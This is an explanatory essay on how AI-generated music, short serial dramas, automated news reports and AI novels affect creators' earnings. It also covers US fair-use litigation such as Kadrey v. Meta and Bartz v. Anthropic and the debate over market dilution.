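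That isn't impossible. In 2025 Deezer put AI's share of streams at about 0.5%, so that share has grown between twofold and sixfold in about a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year for two more years, it would go from 3% to 20%. But much of the recent growth may be fraud, which earns nothing when a service catches it, and some services now exclude AI music, including Bandcamp, which banned it in January 2026.

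The much higher figure for music libraries fits the idea that anonymity matters, but it is a forecast and doesn't show that composers have lost the money. CISAC's audiovisual forecasts also varied by occupation, with 56% of revenue at risk for translators who work on subtitles and dubbing, compared with 15% to 20% for screenwriters and directors. If formula mattered most, the writers of formulaic television should have been nearer the top.

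### Short serial dramas

Short serial dramas, also called microdramas, are series filmed upright for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. A series often has 50 to 100 episodes, nearly all ending on a cliffhanger. The first few are free, and viewers then buy more episodes, subscribe or watch advertisements to continue. The plots come largely from online romance and revenge fiction. For example, a cleaner turns out to be a billionaire's missing daughter, or a man divorces his wife without knowing that she owns the company he works for. In China, where the format took off, short dramas brought in more money than cinemas did in 2024.

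To make a short serial drama with AI, a producer starts with a script, which a language model can draft, and generates reference pictures of each character and room. An image model uses these to draw the first frame of every shot. A video model then animates each frame into a clip a few seconds long, and other programs add voices and match the lips to the words. An editor discards the faulty clips and joins the rest.

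Keeping characters consistent is as much of a problem in short serial dramas as in comics, but the format hides some of the errors. Most shots are brief close-ups on a small screen, so viewers have little chance to notice inconsistencies in the background.

Filmed series for English-speaking audiences commonly cost between $100,000 and $300,000 to make. AI can remove most of the spending on actors, crews and locations, but not the cost of advertising, which is often larger than the production budget. For example, if a series costs $200,000 to make and $600,000 to advertise, cutting the production cost by 90% lowers the total from $800,000 to $620,000, a saving of 22.5%.

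Someone with $20,000 can therefore make a series but can't easily get anyone to watch it, so low-cost entry matters less than it does on Amazon. Companies that already advertise heavily may benefit most. For the price of one filmed series, they can generate ten, show each to a small audience and spend the advertising money on the one that people keep watching.

Audiences don't seem to insist on human actors. In an earlier column on AI-produced microdramas in China, Barmack said viewers would watch AI actors. He sees much less demand for clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, although its footage could be astonishing. The difference may be the story. Unlike a spectacular clip with no plot, a cliffhanger gives viewers a reason to come back, even if an actor's face looks slightly wrong.

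People watch AI series, but that doesn't show how much work actors and crews have lost. If a company generates a series it would otherwise have filmed, the whole cast and most of the crew lose their fees, while the writer may keep the job. If the company would never have paid to film the series, nobody loses a fee directly, although the series may still draw viewers away from filmed ones. Demand for freelance video work on Upwork grew relative to other jobs over the same period, which is a reason not to assume that generated video simply replaces paid work.

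Romance publishers are well placed to supply stories for short serial dramas. They own or can license thousands of formulaic novels, with simple casts, familiar conflicts and endings that readers have already approved. Harlequin has already adapted its novels as comics for Japanese readers. A romance that sold a few thousand copies would not justify a $200,000 filmed production, but it might justify a $20,000 AI-generated one. If her contract gives her a share, the author could then earn an adaptation fee that she would never have expected from a filmed version.

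Formula is a more plausible explanation for the outcome in short dramas than in music, because viewers follow the plot and a familiar plot is easy to describe in a brief. But the actors' anonymity also helps. Many viewers choose a series for its premise and couldn't name anyone in the cast, so a producer loses little by generating the actors, whereas a film star's fans would be harder to satisfy.

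### Earnings reports and match reports

News agencies automated their most formulaic writing years before language models could do it. In July 2014 the Associated Press started using software from Automated Insights to report on company earnings. Editors wrote templates with gaps for the numbers and rules for choosing the words. If profit per share was higher than analysts had forecast, for instance, the software could write that the results beat expectations.

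Earnings reports, unlike category romances, are therefore routine work in Autor and colleagues' sense. If writers lose work because their writing is predictable, financial reporters should have been among the first to lose their jobs.

The Associated Press said that no reporter lost a job when it automated earnings stories. Its staff had been writing about 300 of these stories a quarter, and the software soon produced about 3,000. At most a tenth of the automated stories could have replaced ones that people used to write. The rest covered companies that the agency had never had time to cover. The agency estimated that automation freed about a fifth of the time its journalists had spent on earnings, and said they used that time for other reporting.

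American newspapers lost more than half their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. The decline started six years before the Associated Press began automating stories, when advertising was already moving from newspapers to the internet. It also affected reporters whose work no template could produce, such as those who covered courts and town councils.

Automated sports reports had a rougher reception. In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett paused its use of an AI service that turned high-school scores into articles, after readers mocked the results. One article still had placeholders where both teams' mascots should have been, and another called a game a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Investors mainly need the numbers from an earnings report, but parents reading about their daughter's match probably know the score already and want to read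 about how she played, which the software had no data on.

These reports were automated so early because they are formulaic, but that doesn't explain which journalists lost their jobs. Nobody had been paying for most of the new stories, and the software expanded the agency's coverage rather than letting outsiders into the trade. The time saved could still have eliminated a job later, if the agency didn't replace a reporter who left.

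## Copyright and the claim that AI books flood the market

American authors have sued several AI companies for copying their books to train language models. The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges disagree about whether this defence should fail if AI books take sales from human ones. If it should fail for that reason, formula writers may have the best case, even though they would struggle to show that any particular AI book copied theirs.

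### What fair use asks about the market

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Under the first factor, a defendant does better if the copying was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important. Under that factor, judges must consider both the harm the defendant has already done and what would happen if similar copying became widespread.

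A lost sale counts under the fourth factor only if the new work substitutes for the old one. A cruel parody may put people off a novel, but they don't buy the parody to read in its place, so the novelist's lost sales don't count.

An author whose book helped train a model could claim three kinds of harm. The model might reproduce so much of the book that people don't need to buy it. The author might lose a fee the developer would otherwise have paid for permission. Or the book might lose sales to competing AI books that don't repeat a sentence of it, which lawyers call market dilution.

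### Romances, spy novels and the next Agatha Christie

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be illegal, but he ruled for Meta because of the evidence in front of him.

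He rejected the authors' two main arguments. The first was that Llama could reproduce text from their books, but neither side's expert said it could reproduce more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors had lost licence fees. He found this circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so the owner would win every fair use case.

Chhabria called dilution a potentially winning argument. In an ordinary case, a judge compares an original with one later work, which can indirectly take only a few of its sales, but a language model can generate millions of competing works. He wrote that if someone buys an AI romance novel instead of a human one, the AI novel has substituted for the human one, even if it copies none of the text.

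He didn't expect every author to suffer equally.

| Kind of work | Effect that Chhabria expected |
|---|---|
| Typical romance or spy novel | Sales could fall substantially |
| Lesser-known biography of Lyndon Johnson | Sales would suffer |
| Gardening book | Sales could fall greatly |
| News article | Perhaps more vulnerable than a novel |
| Memoir | Unclear, because people read it for its author |
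| *The Catcher in the Rye* | Perhaps none |
| Agatha Christie's mysteries | Probably not much |

Chhabria's choice of romance and spy novels as examples suggests that formula puts authors at risk. But Agatha Christie wrote to a formula too, and he thought AI books would have little effect on her sales, though they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. In his account, Christie's name protects her. His reasoning therefore gives some support to the rival explanation, that unknown authors suffer most because readers have no particular reason to look for them.

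Meta won because the authors had hardly argued dilution. They didn't mention it in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. When they answered Meta's request, they referred briefly to an expert report that cited articles about AI books on Amazon. Meta's expert had testified that sales of the authors' books showed no discernible change shortly after the release of Llama 3. A defendant has to prove fair use, but Chhabria held that the authors couldn't overcome Meta's evidence with speculation.

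He said the authors had left four questions unanswered. Could Llama write whole books, or would it soon be able to? Did the AI books on Amazon compete with theirs? How many sales did they lose to that competition? And how much smaller would the loss have been if developers couldn't copy their books?

### The Copyright Office and the schoolchildren

The U.S. Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in May 2025. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, also uses romance as the example. The Office predicted that if thousands of AI romances go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that trained the model, but it cited no sales figures for romance. It added that AI works can dilute shared royalty funds, like the one behind Kindle Unlimited. The Office argued that the law covers any "effect" on the market,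 though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

Courts don't have to follow the report, which is still a pre-publication version. The Office released it one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before it reportedly fired the head of the Office, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025).

Judge William Alsup, Chhabria's colleague on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had rejected the theory two days before Chhabria's ruling. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, he assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books and held that it made no difference. He reasoned that authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that also produces competitors. He wrote that the Copyright Act exists to advance original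 works, "not to protect authors against competition".

Chhabria called this comparison inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless books and a well-taught child can't. Alsup has a point that the kind of harm is the same, since in both cases readers choose a new book that copies nothing from the old one, but Chhabria has a point that a model can cause much more of it. So they disagree about whether a harm that copyright law normally ignores can matter if it is large enough. Neither ruling binds other judges.

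Alsup ruled against Anthropic on a separate issue, holding that the millions of pirated books it had kept in a general library plainly displaced sales. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Alsup had already held that the training itself was fair use, so the payment was not a price for training, although it is sometimes taken as one. The settlement therefore provides little guidance on whether dilution counts as market harm.

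### Why nobody owns a trope

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. Anyone may write about a vet and her former husband who get stuck in a snowstorm and fall in love again, and anyone may use conventions such as enemies-to-lovers, the breakup near the end and the happy ending. But a writer can't copy another author's dialogue, and copying a long, detailed sequence of original events can also infringe.

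The Copyright Office says that copyright doesn't protect style as a separate element either, though an imitation may sometimes include protected parts of a particular work. If a chatbot rewrites a scene to sound like a novelist's work, she therefore has no copyright claim unless the scene also takes enough of her actual writing. Single phrases are usually too short to protect, which limits what authors can do with the finding by Chakrabarty and colleagues that successful AI books share many rare expressions with existing books.

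A writer doesn't lose the copyright in her own sentences by following a formula. The clearest recent example is *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). In an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Westlaw's headnotes are creative enough for copyright. Headnotes are the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw, a legal research service, adds to judges' opinions. Its editors follow precise guidelines, generally keep to the court's language and aim for no more than 800 characters. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, disagrees. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

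A romance writer who sues over a single AI novel has a weak case because much of what the two books share is genre convention, which anyone is free to use. But the same conventions help her show harm to her market, since a reader who wants a second-chance romance may be satisfied with either book. Under a dilution theory, she objects to the copy of her book that the developer made for training, so her case doesn't depend on whether an AI novel copies protected parts of her book. The AI novels matter only as evidence of how that training copy affected her sales.

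### The argument for dilution and its weak points

The case for an author depends on four premises.

1. AI books compete with the books that the developer copied.
2. This competition substantially reduces the copied books' sales.
3. The reduction would have been smaller without the copying.
4. The loss counts in law even if no AI book reproduces a passage.

The Kadrey plaintiffs offered almost nothing on the first two. An author who sued now could cite Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the Columbia Law School copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who related their sales data to Chhabria's questions. Their data show AI novels among the top titles in every genre and lower launch earnings for novels with no AI text. Chhabria said that any evidence a jury could rely on would have been enough to send the market question to trial. A study like this would probably have met that standard in Kadrey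 if it covered the plaintiffs' own kinds of books.

A defendant would point out that the study found only an association and covers a single shop. Total spending on the novels rose, and earnings fell far less in general romance, the usual legal example, than in mysteries and thrillers. The defendant would also want to examine the publisher's confidential sales figures. Courts normally require expert witnesses to disclose the data behind their opinions, so the researchers might need the publisher's permission to testify about the figures.

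The study covers only novels released since January 2023, and a romance published in 2025 can't have helped train a model finished in 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that copyright law doesn't cover losses to books that the developer never copied. So an author would need to show that older romances in the training data also lost sales to AI books. That seems likely, since readers choose between old and new romances, but the study didn't measure it.

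The authors best placed to sue may have weak claims that AI books reduced their sales. American authors have to register a copyright before they can go to court over it, and many self-published novelists never do. Famous authors can find lawyers more easily, but their readers look for them by name. George R. R. Martin, for example, could have an excellent claim that a company copied his books but struggle to show that AI fantasy novels have reduced his sales.

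The premise about the effect of copying has the least evidence. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but haven't trained on copyrighted books. Suppose a romance would have sold 1,000 copies without AI competition and sells 830 with it. If models trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced sales to 950, copying accounts for 120 of the lost sales. If those models would have reduced sales to 850, copying accounts for only 20.

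Meta's argument that it needed whole books because they make models better helped to justify how much it copied. Chhabria noted that the same argument hurt Meta on the fourth factor, since a better model can write more competitive books. The experiments in which fine-tuning on an author's books made imitations more appealing also suggest that training on books makes a model's writing more competitive, although they used short passages. Nobody has compared the sales of novels written by models with and without copyrighted books in their training data.

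Lost sales are also hard to connect to one company. Coral Hart uses several companies' models, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' study doesn't identify which model wrote a book. An author could answer that the fourth factor covers widespread conduct, so a court should consider what happens when every developer copies books. But Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama in particular could write competing novels.

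The dispute over whether the loss counts at all is about how far copyright should reach. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts an argument from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, can't use copyright to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers prefer them. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution ordinary competition and warns that courts could later apply the rule to other technologies. But an author who relies on dilution can ask the developer to pay for copying her book without asking a court to ban rival romances.

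Sag (2026), a law professor who supports neither side in the OpenAI case, raises a different objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He calls dilution a speculative collective harm that is a poor fit for individual rights. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of novels would write much the same romances if the developer left out any one novel. The damage to romance writers could therefore be large even though each copied book contributed almost nothing to it. Courts can avoid this result by considering the effect of widespread copying, but that lets each author rely on harm that came almost entirely from copying other people's books. Sag accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in some circumstances.

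A defendant could also argue from the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage people to create. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of books without detected AI text hardly fell as AI books spread, so the incentive to write seems to have survived so far. Writers could reply that people already in the profession may keep writing for years after the pay gets worse.

### The law in December 2026

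No published ruling appears to have rejected a fair use defence because of dilution evidence. The 29 September ruling in *ROSS* went against an AI developer, but on simpler facts. ROSS built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, and contractors used Westlaw's headnotes to write its training material. Some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves called it "an ordinary copyright case" in which a company copied material for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with the material's owner.

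Authors can take some encouragement from the ruling against ROSS, because the company lost even though its search engine answered questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. But Westlaw lost customers to one rival product, not to a flood of works by the product's users. The court also stressed that ROSS's AI wasn't generative. Lawyers expect to test almost immediately how far the reasoning extends in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

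The combined New York suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may give the clearest answer on dilution. The companies have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. Outside groups and scholars have filed 56 briefs, and at least 44 of them discuss dilution, according to Kang. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that OpenAI shouldn't rely on *Kadrey* or *Bartz*. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that as OpenAI's models improved, genre novelists would worry more about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". The quote suggests that someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it doesn't show that any novelist lost sales.

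By late November, Stein hadn't decided whether the authors could sue as a class. The decision matters a good deal for formula writers because few romance novelists could afford an economist to study their own sales, but a class could share the cost. In California, another judge is considering music publishers' claims against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in late October, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

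Even a victory for authors might not reduce the number of AI books. Chhabria expected that developers who lost would usually have to buy licences rather than stop training. MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of research on image markets, suggests that copyright protection could reduce crowding out by making AI work more expensive to produce. For novels the effect might be small. A developer with 100 million paying users could recover $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's settlement, by charging each user $15 once. Someone who generates 18 romances a month would hardly notice that charge. Authors would receive some compensation but still face the same competition for readers.
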